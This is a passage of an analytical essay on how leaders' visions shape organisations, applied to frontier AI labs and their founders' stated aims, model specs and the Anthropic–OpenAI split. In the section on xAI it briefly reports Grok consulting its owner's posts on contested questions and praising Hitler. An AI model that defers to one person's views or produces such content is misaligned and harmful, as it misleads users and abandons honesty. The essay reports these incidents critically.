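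The best-known counterexample to Hansmann's argument is Mondragon, a federation of worker cooperatives in Spain's Basque Country. It employs roughly 70,000 people, from factory workers to engineers, and each member has one vote in their cooperative regardless of pay. It has lasted for decades, so a mixed workforce can govern large firms. But the cooperatives limit the gap between their highest and lowest pay, which keeps members' interests closer together and is consistent with Hansmann's argument. Two of the largest cooperatives, Orona and Ulma, voted to leave in 2022 after seeking more autonomy.

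Another reason staff own so few large firms may be that they can seldom afford to finance one. The staff of a frontier lab could not pay for its data centres even if they agreed about everything. The rarity of staff-owned firms is therefore weak evidence about how well staff would make decisions.

German law offers a better test because it gives workers seats on the boards of investor-owned companies, an arrangement called codetermination. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) studied a reform that ended the requirement to give workers a third of the seats in stock corporations formed after August 1994, while slightly older ones had to keep those seats. If worker directors caused paralysis or diverted profits into wages, the older firms should have invested less. Instead, they had more capital, and their workers did not take a larger share of the profits. This is good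 evidence that a company can function well with staff on its board. It is weaker evidence about staff control, because the shareholders' directors could always outvote the workers'.

Discussion can also help without producing agreement. Majority preferences among three options can form a cycle only if each option is somebody's last choice. In the example, the staff who want a pause rank internal use last because they fear secrecy. Suppose the lab offered outside inspectors access to every internal model, and more than three fifths of those staff came to prefer inspected internal use to release. Internal use would then beat both alternatives, although many staff would still prefer something else.

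List, Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues (2013) looked for this kind of change in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, using deliberative polls, which question a sample of citizens before and after they discuss an issue with each other and with experts. After the discussions, people's rankings fitted a common scale better, which makes circles in the group's preferences less likely, though people did not generally agree more about what to do. The effect was smaller on issues that were already prominent. Staff who have argued about AI risk for years may therefore gain less from another meeting than from a new option, such as inspection.

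## How does a leader's vision become the organisation's aim?

A leader can end a deadlocked argument by picking an option, but she needs other people to carry it out. Economists have tried to explain why people follow a leader even when they disagree with her, largely by pointing to vision, meaning her known and settled belief about which course the organisation should take. The belief may be wrong, and in several of their models the leader helps the organisation because she holds it more firmly than the evidence justifies.

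### A known bias makes some work worth doing

Companies often reward an idea only if they end up using it. *Visionaries, Managers, and Strategic Direction* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 2000) argues that this gives an advantage to a chief executive who is biased towards certain projects. Staff who know which projects she favours can expect her to use good work on them, so they have more reason to do it.

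An engineer is deciding whether to spend six months building a tool for inspecting a model's internal workings. She gains 10 units if the lab adopts it, and the effort is worthwhile to her only if her expected gain is more than 4. Under a neutral chief executive, she puts the chance of adoption at 30%, so she expects to gain 3 and doesn't start, even though he might have been delighted to have the tool. Under one known to be enthusiastic about this research, she puts the chance at 60%, expects to gain 6 and goes ahead.

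The drawback is that the leader will sometimes pick a favoured project over a better one, and engineers with other ideas will stop pursuing them. Rotemberg and Saloner suggest letting more objective managers decide which projects to investigate, even though these managers will sometimes depart from the chief executive's strategy. At a lab, a head of research could keep an unfashionable safety project going until it produced results, though the chief executive would still decide whether to use them.

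A leader's bias can also replace a bonus that would be hard to design. Pierre Chaigneau, Alex Edmans and Nicolas Sahuguet argue in a June 2026 working paper that companies may do better with leaders who care too much about important aims that are hard to measure, such as innovation, according to the newsletter ESM. Safety at an AI lab is also hard to measure, since a year without an accident may be due to care or to luck. A board that wants more safety might therefore get further by choosing a chief executive who worries about it than by adding a safety target to her pay.

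### People join, and work hard, where they share the belief

*Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* (Van den Steen, 2005) shows that a manager with strong beliefs about the right course also attracts employees with similar beliefs, which gives the firm direction even in decisions the manager doesn't make personally.

A stripped-down version of the argument needs only one line of algebra. Let p be the chance an employee gives to the lab's course being right, w her reward for each unit of effort if it is, and e her effort. Effort gets more tiring as she does more of it, so let its total cost be e²/2. She chooses e to maximise

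p × w × e − e²/2.

One more unit of effort adds pw to her expected reward and about e to her burden, so she stops at e = pw. If the reward w is 10 for everyone, someone who puts the lab's chance of success at 0.8 supplies 8 units of effort, and someone who puts it at 0.4 supplies 4.

The believer also likes the job more. With these efforts in the formula, her expected gain is 32 and the sceptic's is 8. To make the sceptic want the job as much, the lab would have to double w to 20. A lab that offers everyone the same terms will therefore attract mostly believers, even if it never asks about beliefs at interview.

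But if the sceptic is right and the true chance is 0.4, the believer's average gain is 0.4 × 10 × 8 − 32, which is zero. She has worked twice as hard as her sceptical colleague, and her employer still gets the extra work. A strong vision can therefore help a company while leaving the people who believe in it worse off.

The model is harder to apply to frontier labs because p is only a belief about success. A researcher whose w is negative may refuse to work at a lab because she thinks it very likely to build superintelligence. Sorting at a lab therefore depends on what people want as well as what they expect.

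Colleagues add to the effect. Van den Steen's *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* argues that people prefer to work with those who share their beliefs because they trust them to make the right decisions. Working with like-minded colleagues is pleasant, and it is efficient when the shared belief is correct. It can also make a company more uniform without any instruction from the top.

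People in an organisation can keep behaving alike even after their beliefs diverge. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, show why people may enforce norms that go against their own beliefs and values, so that an organisation's norms drift away from what its members think. They expect this more in attractive organisations. A frontier lab with high pay and famous colleagues fits that description, so outsiders who see its staff defend the company's line can't assume they all believe it.

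In a separate model of strategy, Van den Steen finds that a chief executive's conviction about strategic decisions makes a strategy more likely to happen, but conviction about subordinates' decisions may hinder it. For example, a leader who is certain that the lab should serve businesses before consumers gives everyone something to plan around. If she is equally certain about how engineers should write their training code, she may be overruling people who know better.

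### A leader who won't change her mind

Staff who share a belief still have to guess what the leader will do when new evidence arrives. Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp (2012), in *Leadership, Coordination and Corporate Culture*, describe the problem in four stages:

1. The leader gets some early information and announces a course.
2. Each employee gets some private information and commits his work to the course he expects her to choose in the end.
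3. The leader learns more and chooses the final course.
4. Everyone shares in the result. It is better if employees worked in the same direction, if that direction was close to the final course, and if the final course suits the facts.

Problems arise at the second stage because employees know that the leader may change her mind. Each uses his own information to guess what direction she will finally choose, and their guesses differ. An employee who acts on his own guess harms the whole organisation but bears hardly any of that harm himself. The leader would like to promise not to change direction. But once everyone has acted, their work is already uncoordinated and she can still choose a direction that better fits the facts, so she has a good reason to break the promise.

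Bolton and colleagues call a leader resolute if she trusts her early information more than she should. Employees know she won't change direction much after announcing it, so their actions stay closer to her announcement and to one another's. The drawback is that she adapts too little to what she learns later.

They also work out how resolute she should be. Define the precision of a piece of information as one divided by the variance of its error, so that better information has a higher precision. Let P be the true precision of the leader's early information and L that of her later information. Let φ be the share of P in the combined precision of her early information and one employee's. The best leader then behaves as if her early information had a precision of

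P + φ × (1 − φ) × L / 2.

The second term is the useful amount of overconfidence. For a given L, it is largest when the leader and the employee start equally well informed (φ = ½). It is smaller at either extreme because employees who know almost nothing will follow her anyway, and those who know almost everything will agree with one another without her help.

In the model, overconfidence helps only slightly. If all three precisions equal 1, the best leader treats her early information as 1.125 times as precise as it really is. This cuts the organisation's expected loss from 0.7347 to 0.7333, or by about 0.2%. A leader who ignores all later evidence raises the loss to 1. If the later evidence is ten times as precise, the best leader treats her early information as 2.25 times as precise as it really is. This still cuts the expected loss by only about 2%, while ignoring the later evidence doubles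 the loss.

So the model supports the case against stubbornness much more strongly than the case for resoluteness, at least when all three parts of the result are weighted equally. Bolton and colleagues find that resoluteness is more valuable when coordination matters more. A lab that uses most of its chips for one training run needs a lot of coordination. But it also works in a field where a year-old judgement may be badly out of date, so failing to adapt can do it serious harm.

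Their example from business is Sony under Howard Stringer, who committed the company to the Blu-ray disc. Engineers, film studios and shops would each have preferred to wait and see whether the format caught on, but it could catch on only if they invested. Stringer's steadiness persuaded them to do so. It also discouraged them from exploring other technologies, and Sony risked tying itself to a format that might lose to a rival or go out of date.

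Bolton and colleagues show that a board cannot get the same steadiness from a sensible leader by fining her for changing course. Once staff have committed themselves, the leader and the board both gain by cancelling the fine, and staff who foresee this ignore it from the start. A promise that its makers can later amend, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause, has the same weakness and is easier to change than a stubborn temperament.

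Some evidence suggests that resolute leaders do well. Bolton and colleagues cite work by Steven Kaplan, Mark Klebanov and Morten Sorensen on candidates for chief executive in buyouts and venture-backed firms. Resoluteness and skill at getting things done predicted success better than being a team player did. However, investors had picked those firms, and success meant a return on their money.

### When the leader stops hearing from staff

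In the second, more worrying version of the model, the leader gets her later information by watching what her staff do. If they expect her to pay attention, they act on what they know and she learns from it. If they expect her to ignore them, they follow her announcement instead, and she learns nothing from their work. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling, so two companies with equally able staff can end up with very different cultures. Bolton and colleagues use the word "dictatorial" for the second outcome, in which everyone works in the same direction but none of the staff's private knowledge reaches the leader.

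The more resolute the leader, the harder it is to sustain the first outcome, and beyond a certain point only the dictatorial one remains. If leader and staff start equally well informed, the first outcome requires the company's visible output to be at least 48 times as precise a signal as the leader believes her own first judgement to be. Real leaders have an easier time because they can also ask people what they think, which the model leaves out. Asking helps only if staff answer honestly, and staff who have seen the leader dismiss several warnings may stop giving them.

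If the staff who told Mills that executives had become out of touch with the risks are right, more internal surveys may not fix the problem, because staff would first have to see a warning change a decision.

### Why a founder's choices last

Founders choose before anybody else is there to object. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in *Social Structure and Organizations* (1965) that organisations keep features from the period in which they began. Industries that started in the same era still had similar workforces many decades later. Founders build with the people, money and methods they can get at the time. Those arrangements survive because they still work, because insiders have an interest in them, or because no competitor forces a change. Later researchers called this imprinting.

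The best evidence from young technology firms comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which James Baron, Michael Hannan, Diane Burton and colleagues began in the mid-1990s. They followed nearly 200 Silicon Valley start-ups and asked founders how they had originally meant to run them. The questions covered what would tie employees to the firm (money, interesting work or something closer to love), how the firm would choose them (for skills, potential or fit) and what would control their work (colleagues, professional standards, formal rules or a boss). The answers clustered around a few blueprints.

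Baron, Hannan and Burton reported in *Labor Pains* (2001) that firms which changed the founder's blueprint lost more staff, and that these losses hurt performance. The longest-serving employees were the most likely to leave. In a later summary, Baron and Hannan added that changing the blueprint more than doubled a firm's risk of failing.

A struggling start-up has more reason to change its blueprint and is also more likely to fail, so statistical adjustments can only partly separate the effect of the change from that of the existing trouble. That trouble is a less convincing explanation for the finding about long-serving staff, because it should give newcomers at least as much reason to leave. The finding suggests that people who joined for one kind of company resented finding themselves in another.

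The blueprints were about employment, so a lab could keep its blueprint and change its purpose, or the reverse. But the two probably go together, since many early staff at frontier labs joined because of the purpose. When a lab changes course, the people most likely to leave are also those who remember the original course and could hold later leaders to it. Zarkesh left Anthropic after watching its strategy change, which fits this pattern, though he was far from its first employee.

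The psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued in *The People Make the Place* (1987) that people are attracted to organisations that resemble them, that organisations select people who fit, and that those who don't fit leave. The founder's goals start this process, and as it repeats, the staff become more alike. Schneider saw this as a strength but also a danger, because a company full of similar people may not notice that the world has changed.

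In 1998 Schneider and colleagues tested the idea using personality data from about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations. Managers in the same organisation resembled one another more than chance would predict. This result fits the theory, but any of the three steps could have produced it, or the managers may have become more alike by working together. Rapid growth should weaken the process, because a lab that hires thousands of people in two years has less time to choose carefully, and the misfits have had less time to leave.

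### Writing the vision down

A founder can talk to fifty people but not to five thousand, and most applicants will never meet her, so labs put their vision in writing. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building human-level AI first. Founders' essays reach people who would never read a charter. Anyone thinking of applying to Anthropic can read Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which describes the cures and economic growth that AI might bring, and decide whether that vision appeals to them.

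Charters are usually too broad to settle an argument, so somebody has to say what would count as success. In its Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) divides its charter into five aims: solving the technical problems of AI safety, making safety a universal practice backed by law, strengthening democracy and stability, expanding prosperity, and sharing AI's benefits with everyone. These are much more specific than "the long-term benefit of humanity". The company chose the aims and assessed itself against them, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust adds a commentary.

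Unlike other companies, AI labs write documents describing how their models should behave. A charter works only if staff are persuaded by it, but a lab can train a model directly on the rules in these documents, so the leaders' vision can reach hundreds of millions of users even if the sales team never reads them. Developers in several countries now publish such documents, and Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that there is little independent guidance on writing them.

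Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) opens with the company's mission and its "peculiar position" as a developer of a technology it considers potentially very dangerous. It defends this position with the argument that a careful developer should lead, so that argument is part of a text Anthropic uses to train its models. Amanda Askell was the main author, and the other authors included Carlsmith and the co-founders Chris Olah and Jared Kaplan. Several Claude models also contributed. Anthropic treats the text as the final authority on its vision for Claude and intends all its other guidance and training to agree with it.

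OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) ties the spec to OpenAI's belief that many people should be able to use and shape AI. It treats benefiting humanity as OpenAI's goal, which models should not pursue on their own initiative. The version of 29 October 2026 rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement for situations their instructions don't cover.

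The Spec also sets out who may instruct a model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. OpenAI therefore keeps final authority. Under the Spec, models should report disagreements with decisions, but they must still support correction and shutdown.

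Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, sees method as the main difference between OpenAI's document, which consists of principles and rules for action, and Anthropic's, which stresses character and virtue. He thinks the October changes widened the gap. OpenAI cut or shortened passages about loving humanity and being curious and called them style guidance, which he considers a mistake. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what to do when the five values conflict, as they often will. Most statements of vision also fail to show this, so whoever trains the model has to decide the hard cases.

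Neither document guarantees the behaviour it describes. Anthropic concedes that Claude may not always live up to the constitution. OpenAI tests its models with prompts for each part of the Spec and has another model grade the answers. Researchers wrote the prompts with help from models such as GPT-5, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt by hand. Tests like these can detect when a model doesn't behave as the company wants, but they don't check whether the company keeps to its own stated aims.

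Both documents also have large gaps as statements of direction. They deal with how a model should act, and much less with whether the lab should train the next one, how fast, or whom it should refuse to serve. Anthropic wrote its constitution for its main, generally available models, and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. If a lab builds a special model for one customer, someone there must decide which of the usual rules apply.

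### How much difference do leaders make?

All these mechanisms could be real and still have small effects. *Managerial Style* (2021) notes research finding that top managers' characteristics correlate strongly with their companies' policies on mergers, debt and growth. But a board that wants to cut costs will hire a known cost-cutter, and the correlation would then reflect the board's wishes.

In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar tried to estimate managers' own contribution. They tracked about 500 top managers who moved between large American companies from 1969 to 1999, covering some 600 firms. If a manager's firms both borrowed unusually heavily while she was there, she probably brought the habit with her. After allowing for each firm's lasting characteristics and for the year, knowing who the managers were explained about four percentage points more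 of the variation in firms' policies and performance, on average. For return on assets, a measure of profit, the share explained rose from roughly 72% to 77%. Managers mattered more for some policies, including acquisitions and cost-cutting.

Executives don't move between firms at random. A firm may hire someone who borrowed heavily elsewhere because it has already decided to borrow. In 2013, Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce therefore looked at chief executives who left because of death, illness or ordinary retirement. Their firms did not change policy unusually much afterwards. The researchers also scrambled the data so that managers were matched with firms they had nothing to do with, and the usual statistical tests still found significant "manager effects".

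In 2014, Markus Fitza raised a related doubt about studies of why company profits vary, which had mostly credited chief executives with 10% to 30% of the variation. Chief executives serve for only a few years, so luck can look like skill. If a firm's profits varied purely at random for 20 years while four chief executives served five years each, the differences between their records would account, on average, for 3/19 of the variation, or about 16%, even though none of them had any influence. Fitza concluded that much of the measured effect could be chance.

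Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that Fitza's method overstated the role of chance. They used multilevel models, which allow for short records, and still found an effect well above what luck would produce. Fitza answered in the same journal that most of the effect was chance. The dispute is partly about statistical technique, but it is a good reason to discount any raw percentage. Adjusted measures like Bertrand and Schoar's correct for the number of managers, but a run of good years can still be mistaken for a good manager.

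Illness offers a cleaner test, because its timing doesn't depend on the company's strategy. In *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon used Danish hospital records to study how firms performed when their chief executives were in hospital. Profits and investment fell, while the absence of other senior executives had no similar effect. The declines were larger in growing firms and in industries that depend heavily on skilled people. Frontier labs fit both descriptions, so their leaders may well matter more than the average chief executive, although most Danish firms are far smaller.

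Profit is a poor measure of whether a leader has changed what a technology is for, because a leader who sells to armed forces could earn the same return as one who refuses. A better study would compare what labs train, release and refuse to do before and after a change of leader, but there have been very few such changes because founders still run most of the frontier labs.

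## What do the labs' founders believe, and does it show in what their companies do?

Even when a lab hasn't changed leaders, researchers can compare its founder's stated long-term goal with the company's decisions. A match is weak evidence by itself that the goal shaped those decisions, since a founder can always describe a profitable decision as a matter of principle. The evidence is stronger if the founder stated the goal before the decision, or if acting on it left the company worse off in some way.

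### Sam Altman: AI in as many hands as possible

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They say in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people's control over the future is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they set no first limit and name nobody to enforce it.

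Altman's older and more general aim is to spread power widely. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) contrasts a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which power is decentralised among people. He wants general AI in the hands of as many people as possible. In October, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, he described three outcomes to his staff: an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, a merger of the leading labs, and a single company so far ahead that it could stop everyone else. He preferred the inspectorate and rejected the single company, according to 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), a Chinese account of the talk.

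A lab pursuing this endgame would probably release AI early and broadly and buy a great deal of computing power, and OpenAI has done both. Altman admits that buying so much on relatively little revenue looks weird, and says he does it because he believes in universal prosperity. He also argues that society needs to experience each new level of AI in turn, so that people have time to adapt. In an August interview, he said that real use, incident reports and corrections make AI safer than trying to foresee everything in a laboratory, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman：我们高估了AI改变世界的速度* (2026).

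OpenAI developed some of its products for commercial reasons. Early in 2025 the company worried that revenue would not keep up with its purchases of computing power, so it moved into consumer apps and media partly to put the chips to use. Altman gave this explanation in a July 2026 interview, summarised by 龙 in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. He now finds the worry absurd because revenue grew so fast. OpenAI later dropped Sora, its video generator, to concentrate on coding agents and other work.

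Broad access is also far from decentralised power. OpenAI decides what ChatGPT will do and can withdraw it, even if a billion people use it. The company did publish the weights of two models in 2025, but not those of its frontier models.

Altman also told staff in October that OpenAI could not give up its competitive edge while it waited for others to agree. That is hard to reconcile with the charter, in which OpenAI counts its mission as fulfilled if its work helps others achieve it. He could answer that a lab that falls behind loses influence over the rules, which may be true, but every lab can make the same argument.

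### Dario Amodei: a careful company at the front

Amodei trained as a biologist and started working on AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the fastest way to find treatments for disease. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build and govern it. He therefore thinks how to build AI matters as much as whether to build it.

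Amodei (2026) published the first part of *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. In the essay, he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of one that became curable a few years later. He presents the race to the top as a middle way between building AI recklessly fast and refusing to build it. Refusing, he argues, would give up such cures or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. His new conclusion is that labs must also slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up.

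Given his endgame, we would expect Anthropic to sell frontier models with strict safeguards, which it does, and to take a hard line on who else gets the technology. He wants tighter controls on chip exports, according to Stan's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (2026). Anthropic was also the only major AI company that did not sign a July 2026 letter supporting open-weight models, as 凤凰网's *奥特曼：担心AI落入少数强权之手 有些人过于紧张* (2026) reports. Both positions make sense if the risk depends on who builds the technology. They also suit Anthropic commercially, because free models compete with Claude and export controls hold back Chinese rivals.

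The best evidence against a link between founders' beliefs and their companies' actions comes from Anthropic's share-listing documents. By Mowshowitz's reading, they mention the danger to humanity only briefly, and the business plan they present to investors depends on recursive self-improvement, without which the company expects to lose to its rivals. Yet *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement among the principles in Amodei's November essay.

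A company that asks for a rule binding everyone but refuses to slow down alone may be sincere, or it may want a reputation for caution without giving up much. A vote on such a law would help show which is true of Anthropic, especially if the company lobbied for a version that hurt its own plans.

### How a quarrel at OpenAI produced Anthropic

Amodei developed this position inside OpenAI, where he rose to lead research. Seven former employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and several people who had worked with them told Nolan that safety was the main reason. The founders thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some of Nolan's sources added that Altman and Amodei did not get on. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal interviewed current and former staff of both companies for a much longer account, which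 To Vima republished in 2026. In their account, these reasons are very hard to separate.

Amodei and Brockman first argued before Amodei had joined OpenAI. In early 2016 Amodei shared a house in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé Holden Karnofsky, who ran a philanthropy linked to effective altruism. Brockman, a frequent visitor, said that AI's makers should tell all Americans what was coming. Amodei thought they should tell the government first about sensitive matters, such as how fast the technology was moving. Brockman later saw this as a basic difference between OpenAI and Anthropic.

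Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016. The next year Musk, then its main funder, asked for a spreadsheet of what each employee had contributed, and between 10% and 20% of the 60 staff lost their jobs. Amodei thought this was needlessly cruel. Later in 2017 an adviser he had hired suggested that OpenAI could help coordinate AI companies and governments. Brockman thought OpenAI could use this to raise money, by selling artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. The idea did not last long, but Amodei thought it was close to treason and considered leaving.

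Musk left in early 2018. Amodei agreed to stay if Altman promised that Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, would not be in charge. Amodei then found out that the two men had Altman's word that they could fire him if he did a bad job. The two promises don't strictly contradict each other, but being able to fire Altman would give Brockman and Sutskever a good deal of power over him, and Amodei felt misled.

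The next fight was over who could work on the language project, which produced the GPT models. Daniela Amodei was leading it with the researcher Alec Radford. Brockman wanted to join, and both Amodeis refused. When Altman asked them to reconsider, Daniela offered to step down from the project if he let Brockman in, and Altman gave way.

In 2019 Altman tried to make peace by making Amodei vice president of research and promising the board that Amodei would get as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in". This was a side payment of the kind Cyert and March described, with authority and credit exchanged for cooperation. The arrangement lasted a few months. Altman then accused the Amodeis of encouraging staff to send the board complaints about him. They denied it, and so did the executive he had named as his source. By March 2020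 the leaders were writing hostile reviews of one another.

Late that year Altman went to Amodei's house and asked him to stay. Amodei said he would need to report directly to the board and could not work with Brockman. In his last weeks at OpenAI he wrote a memo about two kinds of AI company. A market company tries to improve the world by selling useful products, while a public-good company does safety research and deals with the dangers and opportunities of general AI. He thought the best mix was 75% public good and 25% market. Within weeks he, his sister and nearly a dozen colleagues had left.

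Amodei's demand to report to the board may have reflected ambition, a belief that the technology could be catastrophic and that his boss broke promises, or both. His motives are hard to judge because the people who remember these events now work for rival companies or have taken sides. The memo is still good evidence of a real disagreement about what an AI company is for, because he wrote it before Anthropic had anything to sell.

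The two sides could not divide the work and stay together, because they were competing to control the same models. The split settled the argument inside each company and made each more uniform in its views. Anthropic started with mostly safety-minded staff, while OpenAI lost some of its most influential advocates of caution, including the people who had run its most important research. Suppose that 40 of a lab's 200 staff put safety first, and 12 of them leave to start a new company. The share of safety-first staff at the lab falls from 20% to about 15%, while at the new company it is 100%. The real numbers are unknown, but a small group of senior staff can change the balance by more than this.

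Differences emerged within both companies after they separated. OpenAI's remaining leaders fell out over safety in 2023, and Anthropic hired people with other aims as it grew. The original quarrel also continued in public, with no shared boss or board to settle it. According to Hagey and Jin, Amodei has compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. Separating probably made both companies easier to run, but it also added a competitor to the race that Amodei now wants to slow.

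### Demis Hassabis: AI as a tool for science

In his October talk, Altman called merging the leading labs the "Demis" plan. Hassabis has long argued that the last steps towards general AI should be a joint international effort, like the physics laboratory CERN. At Davos in January 2026, he said he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one.

Demis Hassabis's ultimate goal is scientific. DeepMind's early slogan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that, given the choice, he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and built more systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists could previously find these shapes only through slow and expensive experiments. DeepMind put more than 200 million of AlphaFold's predictions online for free, and the work won Hassabis a share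 of the 2024 Nobel prize in chemistry. Few companies interested only in profit would have spent years on proteins and then given the results away.

DeepMind shared less of the next version, AlphaFold 3. It described the system in the journal Nature in May 2024 without releasing the code, and limited how scientists could use the system. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that Hassabis also founded and runs, was already using it. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, and in November DeepMind released the code for academic use. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepMind had begun to delay some research papers to protect its competitive position.

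Hassabis's remark to the Guardian is evidence against a close link between his beliefs and Google's decisions. After ChatGPT's success, Google wanted a competitor quickly, and he led the effort to build it. His preferences explain why DeepMind does so much science, but not the order in which Google released its products. He is an executive in a much larger company, so he can push for projects but doesn't make the final decision.

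### Elon Musk: build it because nobody will stop

Musk has warned for more than a decade that AI could destroy humanity. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause was unrealistic, so he would try to build a good superintelligence. He theorized that a "maximally curious" AI that cared about truth would protect people because they are more interesting than an empty planet. The theory is weak because an AI could be curious about people without caring about their welfare, just as biologists experiment on mice they find interesting.

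xAI caught up quickly, as a latecomer must if its rivals will not stop. It built the first stage of its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 122 days. A preference for truth over politeness would also explain why its Grok models refuse fewer requests than competing models do.

But Musk's opinions interfered with truth-seeking. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for his posts before answering questions about contested subjects. Earlier that month, a previous version of Grok praised Hitler after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without the usual report on its risks. A founder guided by Musk's fear would have made that report a priority, though none of this proves that the fear is insincere.

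### Mark Zuckerberg: open weights and the retreat from them

Meta was sharing model weights well before Zuckerberg published his case for openness. In February 2023 it offered the first Llama model to approved researchers, and somebody leaked the weights online within about a week. Meta released Llama 2 for general use that July. Zuckerberg published his main defence of openness a year later, in a letter called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Besides the usual arguments about power and outside scrutiny, he argued that openness protects developers from depending on a competitor's closed system, as Meta had depended on Apple's phones. He added that selling access to models was not Meta's business.

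That last argument was the most candid. Because Meta made its money from advertising, it could give models away without losing sales, and could weaken companies that charged for theirs. The decision therefore suited Meta's business as well as its founder's beliefs.

Zuckerberg's position began to change in July 2025, in an essay called *Personal Superintelligence*. He argued for giving each person an AI that helps them pursue their own goals, rather than building a central system that does all the valuable work while people live on the proceeds. He also warned that superintelligence would bring new safety problems, so Meta would need to be careful about what it made open. In April 2026 the company released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory. It kept the weights private but said it hoped to open later versions.

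Safety concerns could explain the retreat. In April 2024, before he had any obvious reason to change policy, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing weights if a model's abilities made releasing its weights irresponsible. But commercial reasons fit the timing at least as well. Llama 4 had disappointed developers in April 2025, Meta had just spent billions of dollars on new researchers and a stake in the data company Scale AI, and rivals could learn from anything it published. Two weeks before the essay appeared, the New York Times reported that senior members of the new laboratory were discussing a closed model.

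Meta still argues publicly for openness. In August 2026 凤凰网 listed it with Nvidia and Microsoft among the companies that thought the United States needed open-weight models to compete with China. Zuckerberg's aim of giving everyone a personal AI has been fairly stable, but it is compatible with either releasing model weights or keeping them closed, so nobody could have used it in 2024 to predict which policy Meta would choose.

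### Liang Wenfeng and Ilya Sutskever

Liang rarely gives interviews, but in July 2024 he told the Chinese business publication 暗涌 that he wanted to build general AI and that China should contribute original research instead of following others. He thought a closed model gave its maker only a temporary lead, and that a company's lasting advantage was its people and what they had learned. He expected publishing research to earn respect and attract talent, and called it a matter of culture more than of business.

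DeepSeek has largely done what he described. In January 2025 it published R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, under a licence that lets anyone use it commercially. It also explained the training method in enough detail for other labs to copy much of it. High-Flyer's money made this easier, because DeepSeek had no outside investors demanding quick sales.

But openness was also a sensible strategy for a little-known Chinese company. Foreign customers who would not send their data to China could run the model on their own machines, and DeepSeek did not have enough chips to serve every customer itself. It also kept its training data private. A better test of Liang's belief in openness would be whether DeepSeek releases a model that it could sell for much more by keeping it closed. Liang has said very little in public about what he would do with a model that was dangerous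 to publish.

Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, has put safety before products more completely than any of the others. In July 2023, he and his colleague Jan Leike warned that nobody had a way to steer or control a superintelligent AI (The Washington Times, 2023), and they gave a new team at OpenAI four years to find one. He left in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence, which planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors still gave it billions of dollars. By November 2025 he was less sure of the plan. He told Patel that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually so that people could see what it could do, which is closer to Altman's view.

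### Did the belief or the decision come first?

If founders' beliefs guide their companies, a founder's views should usually change before the company's direction does. The dates below allow a rough check.

| Founder | Change in what he said | What the company did | Which came first in public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | Raised a joint pause with staff in September 2026 and proposed limits in November | Halted some training in the summer and again in September | The first halt |
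| Amodei | Called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026 | Disclosed a training delay in November | The statement |
| Musk | Signed a letter for a six-month pause in March 2023 | Registered xAI about two weeks before the letter | The company |
| Zuckerberg | Warned in July 2025 that Meta might open fewer models | Released a closed model in April 2026 | The statement |

Altman has the clearest record. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that nobody knew how far beyond human intelligence AI could go, "but we are about to find out". According to *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), he said in July 2026 that the great struggle of the period was between AI authoritarianism and freedom, and that trading freedom for safety had always been a loss in the long run. In late August he was still criticising people who would make that trade.

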